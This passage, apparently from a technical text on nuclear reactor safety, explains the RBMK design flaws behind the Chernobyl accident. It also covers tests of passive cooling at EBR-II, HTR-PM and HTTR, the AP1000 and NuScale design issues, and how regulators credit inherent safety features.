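With fewer absorbers in the core, water accounts for a larger share of neutron absorption, so losing it has a larger effect. As the fuel burns, plutonium replaces some of the uranium-235, which also raises the void coefficient. The 1991 report of a Soviet commission under N. A. Shteynberg, an annex to the IAEA's report, says the designers accepted a high coefficient to get more energy out of each load of fuel.

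The designers' calculations suggested this was tolerable. They predicted that reactivity would rise to +2β as the coolant turned to steam, then fall, and become negative once the water had gone. They therefore expected a reactor that lost all its water to shut itself down, and did not study how to stop it after a leak. Calculations in 1980, 1985 and 1987 gave +5β for the same event. At that level the power would double every few hundredths of a second.

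The commission and the international experts disagree about what the designers had claimed. The experts say that the design documents gave a negative void coefficient for both the first fuel load and steady operation, while the commission says that the designers had foreseen a high positive value. They may have read different documents. Neither says that anyone had reconciled the calculations with the measurements, which began in 1973.

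The high coefficient also made the reactor hard to control. At about +5β, power could become lopsided across the core in three minutes. In 1976 the authorities decided to use slightly richer fuel, with 2 per cent uranium-235 instead of 1.8, and to add local automatic controls. But once the richer fuel had burned about as long as the fuel in Chernobyl's Unit 4 had by April 1986, the coefficient was close to +5β again, even with the normal number of control rods in the core. All of these measurements came from reactors running at more than half power, and there were no measurements or calculations for lower power.

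### A margin measured in rods

The control rods absorb neutrons too, so their positions also affected the void coefficient. Soviet operators tracked these positions with the operating reactivity margin, which is roughly the number of fully inserted rods that would absorb as much as all the partly inserted rods together. Unit 4 had 211 rods. The rules required a margin of 26 to 30 rods at full power, the chief engineer's permission to operate below 26, and a shutdown at 15.

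The operators thought of the margin as a reserve for keeping the power evenly spread. The IAEA found that they did not know a low margin also raised the void coefficient and left most rods too far out to stop the reaction quickly. The rulebook did not mention either effect. The computer that calculated the margin was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to work through its measurements. A low margin triggered no alarm or automatic shutdown. The designers had not seen the need for a prompt reading, just as Three Mile Island's designers had not seen the need for a water-level gauge.

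### Rods that first added reactivity

Pressing the emergency button in an RBMK could make trouble in the reactor worse for several seconds, because of how the control rods were built.

Most rods had a length of graphite hanging below the part that absorbs neutrons. When a rod was out, the graphite kept water from filling the channel, so pulling the rod out had more effect. The core was 7 metres high and the graphite about 4.5, which left 1.25 metres of water above the graphite and 1.25 below. When the rod started down, its absorber entered the top of the core while the graphite pushed the water out of the bottom. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so the reaction at the bottom sped up.

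The effect depended on where the other rods were. Calculations after the accident gave three cases:

- With a margin of about 30 rods, an emergency shutdown cut reactivity strongly from the start.
- At 15, it took away less than 1β in the first six seconds.
- At 7, it added reactivity for the first eight seconds.

The rods moved at 0.4 metres a second, so they needed about 18 seconds to go all the way in. Engineers call an emergency shutdown a scram, and this fault became known as the positive scram.

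### The test on 26 April 1986

The staff of Unit 4 were testing whether a turbine still spinning after its steam was cut off could power some cooling pumps during a blackout. The plant should have run this test before the unit opened in 1983. They planned to run it at 700 MW or a little more, but the grid controller in Kiev asked for a delay, and the reactor stayed at about half power for another nine hours. At reduced power, xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, builds up in the core. Operators have to pull out control rods to keep the reaction going.

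| Time | Thermal power | Margin, in rods |
|---|---|---|
| 25 April, 01:06 | reduction begins | 31 |
| 07:10 | 1,500 MW | 13.2 |
| 15:20 | about half | 16.8 |
| 23:10 | about half | 26 |
| 26 April, 00:28 | falls to 30 MW | not recorded |
| 01:22:30 | 200 MW | 6 to 8 |

The commission could not establish why the power collapsed at 00:28. The operators could raise it only to 200 MW, and decided to go ahead with the test at that level. All eight main pumps were running, two more than usual, so there was very little steam in the core and almost all the water could still boil.

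The test began at 01:23:04, and nothing required action for the next 36 seconds. Then an operator pressed the emergency button, and nobody has established why. Three seconds later, about the time a rod took to travel 1.25 metres, instruments signalled that the power was too high and rising too fast. The rods jammed partway down, probably because bursting fuel tubes had lifted the structure above the core.

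The IAEA experts think the positive scram was most likely the last step in the accident, though they add that this may never be certain. They considered it more important that a failing pump or a burst fuel tube could have caused nearly the same accident. Unlike a self-limiting reactor, Unit 4 could have exploded that night from any of several faults, and a complete list of them would not have made it safe.

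### Warnings from Leningrad and Ignalina

On 30 November 1975 an accident at Leningrad's first RBMK released radioactivity. The official cause was a manufacturing defect in one fuel tube. The staff had been running the reactor with a margin well below 15 rods. Specialists who reviewed the design in 1976 evidently suspected the reactor itself, because they asked for urgent work on its response to steam. The Kurchatov Institute, the RBMK's scientific manager, wanted an additional, faster shutdown system, but nobody built one before 1986. Operators of the other RBMKs never learned the real causes of the accident.

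In 1980 a study by the design institute listed most of the reactor's dangerous tendencies, including the effects of a low margin and of used fuel, and the tendency at low power for power peaks to exceed ten times the average. In late 1983, engineers measured the positive scram during the startups of the first reactor at Ignalina, Lithuania, and of Chernobyl's Unit 4. That December the Kurchatov Institute warned that an emergency shutdown after a drop to half power might add reactivity, and that closer analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations.

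In 1984 the chief designer's organisation told all RBMK plants that it intended to limit the number of fully withdrawn rods to 150 and to keep the others at least half a metre inside the core. Nobody put the limit into the operating rules. According to the IAEA, people widely believed that the conditions in which the effect mattered would never occur. The commission thinks that the proposed package of new rods, further analysis and limits on withdrawal might have prevented the accident. The 150-rod limit was weak by itself, because it would still have allowed a margin of only three to five rods.

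### From INSAG-1 to INSAG-7

The first international account was the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), usually called INSAG-1. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG) prepared it with Soviet experts. It accepted the Soviet explanation that an extremely improbable series of violations by the staff caused the accident. An article in Nuclear Engineering International argues that Western professionals endorsed this emphasis on human error while trying to reassure the public that such an accident could not happen in their own countries.

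The 1992 report, INSAG-7, revised several of the charges.

| Charge in 1986 | Finding in 1992 |
|---|---|
| Staff broke a ban on running below 700 MW | There was no such ban, though there should have been |
| They switched off the emergency cooling | The chief engineer could allow this, and did; it did not affect the accident |
| They blocked the shutdown signal linked to the turbines | The procedures required this at low power; the signal might only have destroyed the reactor sooner |
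| They ran all eight pumps | No rule forbade it, though some flows were too high |
| They let the margin fall too low | True, and more dangerous than anyone had said in 1986 |

INSAG-7 shifted the emphasis to the reactor's design and Soviet safety regulation, but it still placed some of the blame on the operators. Failures of design, regulation and operation all contributed to the accident, and they call for different remedies.

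Analysts could not calculate some of what happened. They needed three-dimensional models that followed neutrons, heat and water together, and Soviet institutes had none until shortly before the accident. Even afterwards, three such models disagreed about the power surge in the first seconds, giving results of about 3.5, 9 and 80 times the starting level. None reproduced the alarms that came three seconds after operators pressed the shutdown button. In one study, changing the starting power distribution by up to 20 per cent changed the number of fuel assemblies reaching the point of destruction from 5 to 40. The World Nuclear Association's *RBMK Reactors* puts the eventual peak at around 100 times full power, far above any of the three results. But engineers had measured the void coefficient for years, so these limits do not excuse the error about it.

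Some of the people responsible for the design knew about the positive scram, the causes of the Leningrad accident and the size of the void effect, but designers and officials did not pass this information on. The commission argues that if the operators had known how little protection they had, they might have refused to rely on it.

The operators also went outside the permitted range. On 25 April they kept the reactor running for hours with a margin below 15 rods, when the rules required a shutdown, and they ran the test with about half that minimum. When they could not reach the planned power, they changed the test on the spot. The IAEA calls this change most ill judged, which seems right, although no written rule forbade running at 200 MW.

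Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's former deputy chief engineer, disputed parts of INSAG-7 in Nuclear Engineering International. He denied that the high flow had left the water entering the core close to boiling. If he is right, one of the group's two main examples of the operators' carelessness is weaker, but the case against the design does not depend on that example.

### What the modifications changed

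After the accident, Soviet engineers put absorbers back into the cores of the remaining RBMKs. Afanasieva, Burlakov and colleagues (1993) give the number as 80. Removing some of the graphite would have made the reaction depend more on the water, and *Post-Chernobyl changes* (Bastien, 2000) lists this as one way to reduce the void coefficient.

| | April 1986 | After modification |
|---|---|---|
| Void effect | +4β to +5β | about +0.7β |
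| Uranium-235 in the fuel | 2% | 2.4% |
| Fixed absorbers | 1 in Unit 4 | 80 to 90 |
| Normal margin | 26–30 rods | 43–48 rods |
| Margin requiring shutdown | 15 rods | 30 rods |
| Full insertion of rods | 18 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Fast shutdown system | none | 24 extra rods, taking away more than 2β in under 2.5 seconds |
| Lowest steady power | no limit | 700 MW |

The engineers also replaced the old rods with ones that leave no column of water at the bottom.

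The figure usually quoted for the modified reactors is +0.7β. The IAEA gives only an indirect limit, since the designers chose 2β for the fast system to cover a complete loss of coolant with some margin. The agency relied on what Soviet officials told it, and says so for nearly every item.

If +0.7β is right, boiling all the water would no longer take the reactor past β. By the formula above, the power would double about every four seconds, slowly enough for the fast system to act. That is a great improvement, but the void effect is still positive. By the definitions used for chemical plants, the extra absorbers are passive safeguards and the fast rods are active ones, and the reactor needs both.

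At the end of 2025, seven of the 17 RBMKs completed were still running, all in Russia, at the Leningrad, Kursk and Smolensk plants. Chernobyl's last reactor closed in 2000.

### Checks for a reviewer

Soviet rules already called for a power coefficient that was preferably not positive in any operating condition. If it was positive, the designers had to prove the reactor safe in steady running, during changes of power and in emergencies. The safety report for Unit 4 contained no such proof and did not list the departure from the rule, but three state bodies approved it in 1975.

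A reviewer can make such a gap visible by writing down each feedback, each state in which it acts, its sign, and where the sign comes from. For the RBMK in early 1986, part of that table would have read:

| Feedback and state | Sign | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Steam, fresh fuel, above half power | slightly negative | measured |
| Steam, used fuel, above half power | strongly positive | measured |
| Steam, any fuel, below half power | unknown | none |
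| All water lost, used fuel | negative in the design, positive in the 1980 study | calculations that disagreed |
| Rods entering from the top, few others inserted | positive at first | measured in 1983 |

The blank row and the disagreement should each have stopped approval until someone had settled them. A measurement counts only for the range it covers, so a good result at high power is weak evidence about how the reactor behaves at low power.

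The list of states has to include every one the reactor can physically reach, even those forbidden by a rule, unless a device enforces the rule. The commission gives an example in which the staff make no mistake. A fault at full power triggers an automatic reduction to 200 or 300 MW, with a margin of 26 rods. About an hour later, xenon has brought the margin below 15. The rules then require a shutdown, which could destroy the reactor.

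The reviewer also needs to know the size and speed of each feedback. Rods have time to act against a positive feedback that stays well below β, but not against one that can exceed it. The shutdown system needs a separate row for each position its rods may start from.

The table can go out of date because owners change their fuel and operating habits. The IAEA warned that the richer fuel in the modified RBMKs would reduce the void coefficient only if operators did not use it to run each load for longer, because longer runs would build up plutonium and raise the coefficient again.

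## Testing whether passive safety works as claimed

The modified RBMKs still rely on fast rods in an emergency, and any reactor needs cooling long after its chain reaction has stopped. Many newer designs use expanding metal, rising warm water and gravity for part of this work, and these need no diesel generator or alert operator. A few such reactors have performed well in severe tests. In two other designs, reviewers found late that the passive systems might be inadequate even if every part worked.

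### Four kinds of passive

The nuclear industry's usual definitions come from the IAEA's *Safety related terms for advanced nuclear plants* (1991). It follows Kletz in defining inherent safety as the removal of a hazard, and adds that no later event can bring the hazard back. A plant with no combustible materials, for example, is inherently safe against fire. The IAEA equates inherent safety with absolute safety.

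Passive equipment needs no external input to work, though it can still fail. The agency distinguishes four categories.

| Category | Moving fluid | Moving parts | Outside signal | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | No | No | Metal cladding around the fuel |
| B | Yes | No | No | Water circulating by itself through a heat exchanger in a pool |
| C | Sometimes | Yes | No | A spring-loaded relief valve |
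| D | Yes | Yes, to start | Yes, to start | Cooling water that falls by gravity once battery-powered valves open |

A chemical engineer using Hendershot's four kinds of protection would call category D active. So "passive" in a reactor's description can mean a steel wall, or a sensor, a battery and a valve. The drafters considered restricting the word to equipment without moving parts, but decided that it should describe how equipment works, because either kind can be reliable or unreliable depending on how well it is made.

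They also advised against calling a whole reactor inherently safe, and wanted definitions that nobody could have applied to Three Mile Island or Chernobyl before the accidents. An inherently safe reactor would have to be free of radioactive fission products and their decay heat, excess reactivity, and the energy in high temperatures, high pressures and chemical reactions, which appears impossible at any practical size. Anyone who claims inherent safety should therefore name the hazard that has been eliminated.

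### The heat that remains

Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner worked out the standard approximation for the heat from decaying fission products in the 1940s:

P / P₀ = 0.066 × (t^−0.2 − (t + T)^−0.2)

Here P₀ is the power before shutdown, *t* is the time since shutdown and *T* is how long the reactor had been running, both in seconds. After a year of running, *T* is about 31.5 million. One hour after shutdown the bracketed term is 0.194 − 0.032 = 0.163, so the core still produces 1.07 per cent of its former power. After a day the term is 0.103 − 0.032 = 0.071, and the power has fallen to 0.47 per cent.

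| Time since shutdown | Share of former power | Large reactor, 3,400 MW | Small reactor, 200 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.07% | 37 MW | 2.1 MW |
| 1 day | 0.47% | 16 MW | 0.9 MW |
| 3 days | 0.34% | 11 MW | 0.7 MW |
| 14 days | 0.19% | 6.6 MW | 0.4 MW |

The formula is rough, and detailed calculations tend to give somewhat higher figures, but it shows how slowly the heat fades. A day after shutdown, heat from the large reactor could still boil away about 600 tonnes of water a day.

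### Why a small core can cool itself

A core produces heat throughout its volume but can lose it only through its surface. In a tall cylinder of radius *r* metres, each square metre of the side has to pass the heat from *r*/2 cubic metres of core, so doubling the radius doubles the heat that each square metre has to pass.

The amount of power in each cubic metre matters even more. According to Power Magazine, the Chinese reactor HTR-PM produces about 3.2 MW per cubic metre, roughly a thirtieth of the figure for an ordinary pressurised-water reactor. Suppose that a core can lose heat only by radiating it from a perfectly black surface to cold surroundings. One day after shutdown, the surface would need these temperatures:

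| Power per cubic metre when running | Radius | Heat per square metre of side | Surface temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 MW | 1.5 m | 11 kW | about 400 °C |
| 3.2 MW | 3 m | 23 kW | about 520 °C |
| 96 MW | 1.5 m | 340 kW | about 1,300 °C |

Steel loses most of its strength well below 1,300 °C, so the last core needs water or a pump.

The centre of the core is hotter than its edge. In a cylinder of radius *r* that produces heat evenly, the difference settles at *qr*²/4*k*, where *q* is the heat produced per cubic metre each second and *k* is how well the core conducts heat. Doubling the radius therefore quadruples the difference, which is a strong reason to build two narrow cores instead of one wide one.

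The argument resembles the one for the ammonia tank. A core that produces little power per cubic metre also holds few fresh fission products per cubic metre, and passive cooling works because that inventory is low. The drawback is that such a core needs thirty times the volume for the same output.

### Two tests in April 1986

On 3 April 1986, three weeks before the Chernobyl accident, engineers at Argonne National Laboratory twice deliberately removed the cooling from a running reactor, Experimental Breeder Reactor II in Idaho. The reactor produced 62.5 MW of heat and used uranium alloy fuel, and its core sat in a large pool of liquid sodium.

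Planchon, Golden and colleagues (1987) describe both tests in *Results and Implications of the EBR-II Inherent Safety Demonstration Tests*. The emergency rods stayed out each time.

| | Loss of flow | Loss of heat removal |
|---|---|---|
| Starting power | 100% (95% in one passage) | 100% |
| What the engineers switched off | The main pumps, and the mains supply to a small auxiliary pump, which ran on a battery | The pump carrying heat from the pool towards the steam generator, and the automatic start of the shutdown coolers |
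| Shutdown signals still connected | A special one for high core temperature | The normal ones |
| Outcome | Power fell by itself, with no damage | Power fell by itself once the sodium entering the core was about 42 °C warmer |

Hotter sodium made the core and its supports expand, which weakened the reaction. The size of the effect is easy to check in the second test. Going from zero to full power used up 0.30β of reactivity, and each extra degree at the inlet took away about 0.0072β, so 0.30 / 0.0072 = 42 °C was enough to bring the power back to zero. (The paper prints 0.0022 per degree Celsius, evidently a slip in converting 0.004 per degree Fahrenheit.)

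The metal fuel also helped, because it conducts heat well and so was not much hotter than the sodium. Oxide fuel runs hotter inside, so it cools more when the power drops. Cooler fuel strengthens the reaction, as it did in the RBMK, and the sodium then has to become much hotter to hold the power down. Planchon and colleagues calculate that large metal-fuelled reactors would behave like theirs, but they expect less favourable results with oxide, especially in large cores.

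The first test depended on how slowly the pumps stopped. From full power, the engineers predicted the following peak temperatures for the fuel's metal cladding, with an allowance for uncertainty:

- 604 °C if the pumps took 600 seconds to stop
- 672 °C for 300 seconds
- 802 °C for 95 seconds, the time in the April test

Before exceeding the normal limit of 715 °C for events of this kind, the engineers tested how long fuel could survive by heating it until it failed. They also rebuilt the pump controls so that the spinning motor-generators would keep driving the pumps for the full 95 seconds. If both pumps had stopped abruptly at high power, the reactor would have needed its emergency rods. A control rod moving out by mistake could also have overwhelmed the feedback, so the engineers cut power to the motors that moved the rods.

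The reactor therefore had a strong self-limiting response that held for two important accidents, but it was not inherently safe against overheating by the IAEA's strict definition. The result is convincing for that reactor because the engineers had prepared for it with less severe tests since 1974, and the measured sodium temperatures agreed well with their predictions. The result does not cover an oxide core, a much larger plant or pumps that have lost their momentum.

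### China's HTR-PM in 2023

The HTR-PM at Shidao Bay, in Shandong province, uses spherical fuel and helium coolant. The helium leaves the core at 750 °C and returns at 250 °C, according to the German safety organisation GRS. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024) tested each of the plant's two reactor modules at 200 MW of heat by switching off the active power supply entirely. Both cooled down naturally. The researchers tested the cooling over two days, according to the nuclear news agency NucNet.

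The researchers call this the first proof of inherent safety at commercial scale, according to the American Nuclear Society's report *Chinese pebble-bed reactor passes “meltdown” test*. It is much stronger evidence than a test on a laboratory rig, because the same modules went on to generate electricity commercially that December.

NucNet describes the modules as running at full power, but their design rating is 250 MW each. At that rating, each module would have about 25 per cent more decay heat to lose than in the test. Decay heat also depends on how long a reactor has run. By the Way-Wigner formula, a reactor that has run for a week produces half as much heat a day after shutdown as one that has run for a year.

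The modules were also new, and an old core may run hotter in the middle because years of neutron bombardment make graphite conduct heat less well. The pebbles move through the core, making it hard to keep thermometers there, so the hottest fuel temperature in such a reactor is usually calculated. Outside weather may matter too, and *Study on the influence of ambient temperature and RPV temperature* (Xu, Ye and Zheng, 2024) examined how it affects the system that cools the cavity around the reactor vessel. Switching off the power is also only one possible accident, and another is a broken pipe that lets out the helium or lets air into the hot graphite.

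Japan's HTTR, a much smaller reactor that produces only 30 MW, has passed a harsher test. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency ran it at full power, stopped all the gas circulators and kept the control rods out. The core's temperature rose at first, and then negative feedback reduced the reactor's power. According to NEA's *Loss of Forced Coolant (LOFC) joint project extended to 2027*, researchers are now comparing computer models with one of the tests in this series. If the models predict the small reactor well, engineers will have more reason to trust them on larger ones.

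### How weak the driving force is

A main coolant pump in a large water-cooled reactor pushes with several atmospheres of pressure. In natural circulation, the push comes only from the difference in weight between a hot rising column of water and a cooler falling one:

Δp = Δρ × g × H

Suppose the hot water is 50 kilograms per cubic metre lighter than the cold water and the columns are 10 metres high. The pressure driving the flow is 50 × 9.8 × 10 = 4,900 pascals, about a twentieth of an atmosphere. If the falling water weighs 750 kilograms per cubic metre, a pocket of gas filling 67 centimetres of its pipe cancels that pressure and stops the flow. The same pocket would have little effect on a pumped flow.

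Friction is less dangerous than this suggests, because the loop partly corrects itself. When the flow slows, the water spends longer in the core, comes out hotter and drives the flow harder. In a simple loop, the flow varies with the cube root of heat divided by friction. Doubling the friction therefore cuts the flow by 21 per cent and increases the temperature rise across the core by 26 per cent, for example from 50 °C to 63 °C. The extra 13 °C is harmless if the water was 100 °C below its boiling point, but if it was only 10 °C below, the water starts to boil and the calculation no longer applies.

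Heat transfer has no such correction. If scale on a heat exchanger's tubes cuts the heat they transfer per degree by 20 per cent, the temperature difference has to grow by 25 per cent to move the same heat. The IAEA therefore includes corrosion and slow deformation among the things engineers should evaluate before they credit passive equipment with better performance.

### Failure without a broken part

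A passive cooling system can fail even when every valve opens and the water flows, if too little heat gets out. Reliability engineers call this a functional failure, and an event tree needs a branch for it as well as for a stuck valve. To estimate its probability, engineers first define failure, for example as the fuel reaching a certain temperature. They give a range to each uncertain quantity, such as friction, trapped gas and the outside temperature. Then they run a computer model many times with values drawn from those ranges and count how often the cooling falls short.

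As an illustration, suppose a heat exchanger can remove an estimated 20 MW, with a standard deviation of 1.5 MW, and the core produces an estimated 16 MW, with a standard deviation of 1 MW. The margin is 4 MW, with a standard deviation of √(1.5² + 1²) = 1.8 MW. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance that the exchanger removes less heat than the core produces is about 1.3 per cent, which is 13 times the failure rate of a valve that sticks once in a thousand attempts. If the estimate for the exchanger drops from 20 MW to 18 MW, the chance rises to 13 per cent.

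Much of this spread comes from not knowing whether the exchanger works adequately. The answer is the same for every plant of the same design, so building more plants does not average out the error.

The method also needs a lot of computing. If none of *n* runs fails, the analyst can be 95 per cent confident only that the chance of failure is below about 3/*n*. Showing that it is below one in a thousand at that confidence takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. Even then, the runs vary only the quantities the analyst thought to vary. If the model holds a quantity fixed at the wrong value, every run will contain the same error.

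### Condensate in the AP1000

Westinghouse's AP1000, a large pressurised-water reactor, depended on such a figure. If normal cooling fails but the reactor's pipes are intact, natural circulation carries heat from the core to a tank of water inside the containment, the steel vessel around the reactor. The water starts to boil after about four hours. The steam condenses on the inside of the containment, which air and falling water cool from outside. The condensate runs down the wall into a gutter, which returns it to the tank.

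Westinghouse claimed that this cycle could cool the reactor indefinitely. Its calculations assumed that a constant 90 per cent of the water came back, but Britain's nuclear regulator had found no justification for that figure when it finished a detailed assessment in 2011, according to ONR's *GDA close-out for the AP1000 reactor* (2017). Westinghouse's safety case promised 72 hours of cooling, but its longest calculation for this kind of accident covered only about nine hours.

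How long the water lasts depends heavily on the share of steam that returns to the tank as water. If the tank boils off 600 tonnes a day and 90 per cent returns, it loses 60 tonnes a day. At 80 per cent it loses 120, and the water lasts half as long.

Westinghouse told American safety advisers in its presentation *Changes to Passive Core Cooling System Condensate Return* (2014) that its own detailed design work had raised the question. It tested a section of wall 55 feet (17 metres) high and found that less water returned than it had assumed. Water fell from the shallow part of the dome and from plates that held pipes and cables. A girder for the overhead crane also blocked some of the water. The designers had expected water to pass through small holes in the girder's 80 boxes, but not enough did.

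Westinghouse plugged the holes and turned the girder and a stiffening ring below it into gutters with their own downspouts. It also reshaped the main gutter, extended it above the airlock and equipment hatch, and removed many of the plates on the dome. A later review found that these changes did not deal with water condensing inside the girder's boxes, so the company sealed the undersides of the boxes and added four more downspouts.

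ONR's consultants, Amec Foster Wheeler, doubted that the first tests applied at the temperatures of a real accident. In response, Westinghouse ran a second series under realistic conditions, and the results supported its assumptions.

Westinghouse replaced its claim of indefinite cooling with one of "longer than 14 days" on realistic assumptions. On pessimistic assumptions, it could show 72 hours of safe cooling, though at a higher temperature than it had originally promised, and operators would have to switch to another cooling method after about seven days. The company maintained that the plant would have been safe even without the design changes because it had that backup. That may be true, but for years nobody could have shown that the main passive system did what its documents claimed. By the time Westinghouse corrected the design, the Chinese plants had already installed some of the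 affected parts.

### Boron in NuScale's reactor

NuScale, an American company, designed a 160 MW reactor module that uses no main coolant pumps, even in normal operation. Hot water rises through a central riser, cools, and sinks through the ring-shaped space around it, the downcomer. Boron dissolved in the water absorbs neutrons and helps keep the reactor shut down.

During passive cooling, the core boils water, leaving nearly all the boron behind. The steam condenses on cooler surfaces, and almost pure water collects in the downcomer. If something then pushes that water into the core, the chain reaction can restart quickly and damage the fuel. A NuScale document had stated that no credible mechanism for this existed, and NRC staff questioned that claim.

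NuScale applied for approval of its small modular reactor at the end of 2016. *Report on the Safety Aspects of the NuScale Small Modular Reactor* (2020), from the NRC's independent Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), describes changes made in the last months of the review. NuScale added holes to the riser so that borated water could reach the downcomer, and changed the settings that start emergency cooling.

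The holes stop working after emergency cooling begins, because the water level drops below them. Within a few hours, the boron in the downcomer can fall below the amount needed to prevent a restart. Operators cannot measure where the boron is. The company's risk analysis had left these events out, so the committee could not confirm the very low risk the company had calculated. The committee still found reasonable assurance of safety and recommended approval, provided that any future operator worked out how to recover from this state.

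In the NRC's *Evaluation of NuScale Post ECCS Actuation*, a member of the agency's staff disagreed more strongly, arguing that core damage was the most likely result if operators injected water as expected, and that the holes were not an adequate fix. In its reply, the NRC accepted that the downcomer would become dilute but said that staff had reviewed this over 72 hours, along with possible disturbances.

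In *Boron Dilution Events in the NuScale Power Module* (2020), committee member March-Leuba describes three scenarios that he believed nobody had fully analysed. In each, the water rises until it flows over the top of the riser again. This restarts natural circulation, which may sweep the unmixed water into the core, in which case the return of passive cooling triggers the accident.

He thought the full analysis could reasonably wait until the rest of the plant was designed, provided that no one received a licence to build and operate a plant without that analysis. A later version of NuScale's design included a supplementary boron system and mixing pipes in the containment as well as the riser holes, which suggests that the holes alone were not enough.

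### What to ask for

Someone reviewing a passive system can ask for evidence on these points:

- The designer should name the hazard that the system deals with and say what has to happen for it to start. A valve that must open needs tests after long service. ACRS wanted NuScale's emergency valves to prove themselves after long exposure to hot boric acid and radiation, in which deposits can form.
- Any test report should give the starting power, how long the reactor had run, the age of its parts and the outside temperature, and explain how each would differ in the worst real case.
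- If the test used a smaller model, the designer should show which forces and times match the real plant and which do not.
- Calculations should continue until the plant is stable again, including the steps that refill it. A 72-hour limit may be convenient for a regulator, but slow losses can matter on the fourth day.
- The analysis should account for water, gas and anything dissolved in the water at every stage. Adding up the water in the AP1000's tank, or the boron in NuScale's downcomer, needs little more than arithmetic once someone has thought to do it.
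- The designer should state which assumptions would make the system fail, and how far they are from the best estimate. Another team should repeat the calculation with a different computer code, as the NRC did for the AP1000's containment.
- The built plant should match the tested one. ONR expects a future British operator to show that the welds on the containment are no worse than those in Westinghouse's tests.
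- The owner should repeat some measurements as the plant ages. Planchon and colleagues found that small, safe changes in flow and inlet temperature predicted the severe tests well, so an operator can check the feedback without risking the core.

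## Getting a regulator to accept inherent safety features

A designer with this evidence must still persuade a regulator to rely on it. In nuclear licensing, the regulator gives a feature "credit" by letting the safety analysis count on it. Each credit lets the designer leave something else out, and the savings can determine whether a small reactor is worth building.

### What credit buys

| Credit | What the plant can do without | What the regulator has to believe |
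|---|---|---|
| Fewer safety-grade systems | Pumps and diesel generators built to nuclear standards | Passive cooling is enough in the accidents the plant must withstand |
| Functional containment | A thick building that holds pressure | The fuel and other barriers keep the radioactive material in |
| Smaller emergency planning zone | Evacuation plans for the surrounding towns | People outside the fence would receive very little radiation |
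| Fewer operators | Staff whom the regulator examines and licenses one by one | Nobody has to act to keep the public safe |
| Shorter review | Years of questions from the regulator | The design fits a profile the regulator already trusts |

The emergency planning zone around a large American reactor usually extends about 10 miles (16 km) and covers some 800 square kilometres. Since 2023, NRC rules have let small and unconventional reactors base the zone on radiation dose. The zone must include anywhere someone could receive more than 1 rem in the four days after a release. One rem is about what an average American gets from natural sources in three years. If the dose stays below that level beyond a fence 400 metres from the reactor, the zone shrinks to half a square kilometre.

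Staffing rules could depend on the same limit. *Proposed 10 CFR Part 57* (Dickson, Balazik and Kennedy, 2026), a set of NRC staff slides, outlines a new rule for very small reactors. Under it, a plant that needs no operator action to stay under 1 rem could train and designate its own operators and write its own programme for checking that staff are fit for duty. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) estimates that the rule could cut licensing to between 6 and 12 months.

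Most of these credits depend on one claim, that the fuel stays cool enough to hold its radioactive material. If the claim is wrong, the plant may have no pressure-tight building, no evacuation plan for the neighbours and few people on site. The ammonia tank had the same weakness when its switch and alarm shared a sensor. A regulator who grants all five credits on one piece of evidence removes several layers of defence in depth at once.

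### Containment without a containment building

The NRC has long encouraged such designs. In its 2008 policy statement, it said it expected advanced reactors to have larger safety margins or to use simpler, inherent or passive means of staying safe. It asked for reactors that respond slowly, giving operators time, and that depend less on operators' actions. But policy statements are not binding, and many of the NRC's detailed requirements were still written for reactors cooled by high-pressure water.

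The containment building is the clearest example. If a pipe breaks in a water-cooled reactor, the escaping water flashes into steam, and the building has to withstand the pressure and keep radioactive material in. A reactor cooled by liquid sodium runs near atmospheric pressure, so a leak produces no comparable burst of steam.

In 2018 the NRC staff proposed functional containment as an alternative to a leak-tight building in SECY-18-0096, a paper to the Commission, which approved the proposal that December. A functional containment is one or more barriers that together keep radioactive material from reaching the environment. The designer has to show that the barriers limit the release in each kind of event.

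The best-known barrier of this kind is coated-particle fuel, which China's HTR-PM uses. Each particle is about a millimetre across and has a uranium kernel inside layers of carbon and silicon carbide. One HTR-PM module holds about 420,000 fuel balls with roughly 12,000 particles in each, or about five billion particles. If one particle in 100,000 has a defective coating, about 50,000 particles leak, but the other 99.999 per cent still hold their contents. In a conventional containment building, one open hatch can defeat the whole barrier.

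The averaging works only if the defects are independent. Engineers usually expect these coatings to hold up to about 1,600 °C. A much hotter core could damage millions of particles at once, so containment by the coatings depends on the cooling. A conventional plant has a containment building partly in case the cooling fails.

The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, was still asking for clearer criteria for functional containment when it commented on the NRC's next big rule.

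### A dose limit for each frequency

An applicant needs a scale to show that barriers are good enough in each event. The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, wrote one in its guidance NEI 18-04, and the NRC endorsed it in 2020 in Regulatory Guide 1.233.

The applicant lists the event sequences that could affect the plant, known as licensing-basis events. For each one, analysts estimate how often it would happen and what dose a person at the site boundary would receive over 30 days, then compare the pair of numbers with a frequency-consequence target.

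| How often the event happens | Target dose at the boundary |
|---|---|
| Once in 10 to once in 100 years | 1 rem |
| Once in 1,000 years | 5 rem |
| Once in 10,000 years | 25 rem |
| Once in 2 million years | 750 rem |

The target runs in straight lines between its fixed points on a graph with logarithmic scales, so the 5 rem is the square root of 1 × 25. A dose of 750 rem would usually be fatal. The target becomes stricter for larger releases, because frequency times dose falls from 0.01 rem a year for the hundred-year event to about 0.0004 for the rarest event. This avoids the fault that Kaplan and Garrick found in "probability times consequence".

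As an illustration, suppose a reactor loses its pumps once in ten years and then relies on a passive heat exchanger, which has a 1.3 per cent chance of removing too little heat. If that happens, the fuel overheats and someone at the site boundary receives 2 rem. The frequency of this event is 0.1 × 0.013 = 0.0013 a year. The target at that frequency is about 4.2 rem, so the event passes.

Suppose tests show that the exchanger is a tenth weaker than the designers thought, and its chance of falling short is 13 per cent. The frequency becomes 0.013 a year, the target drops to 1 rem, and the same event fails. If the fuel leaked so little that the dose was 0.02 rem, the event would pass at either frequency. A low enough dose makes the frequency estimate much less important, just as a small enough tank made the list of ways it could fail much less important.

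The guidance also sets out how to determine which equipment has to be safety-grade. For events expected between once in 100 and once in 10,000 years, analysts assume that only safety-grade equipment works and check, on pessimistic assumptions, that the dose stays below 25 rem. If the passive exchanger alone can keep the dose below that limit, the pumps can be ordinary industrial ones.

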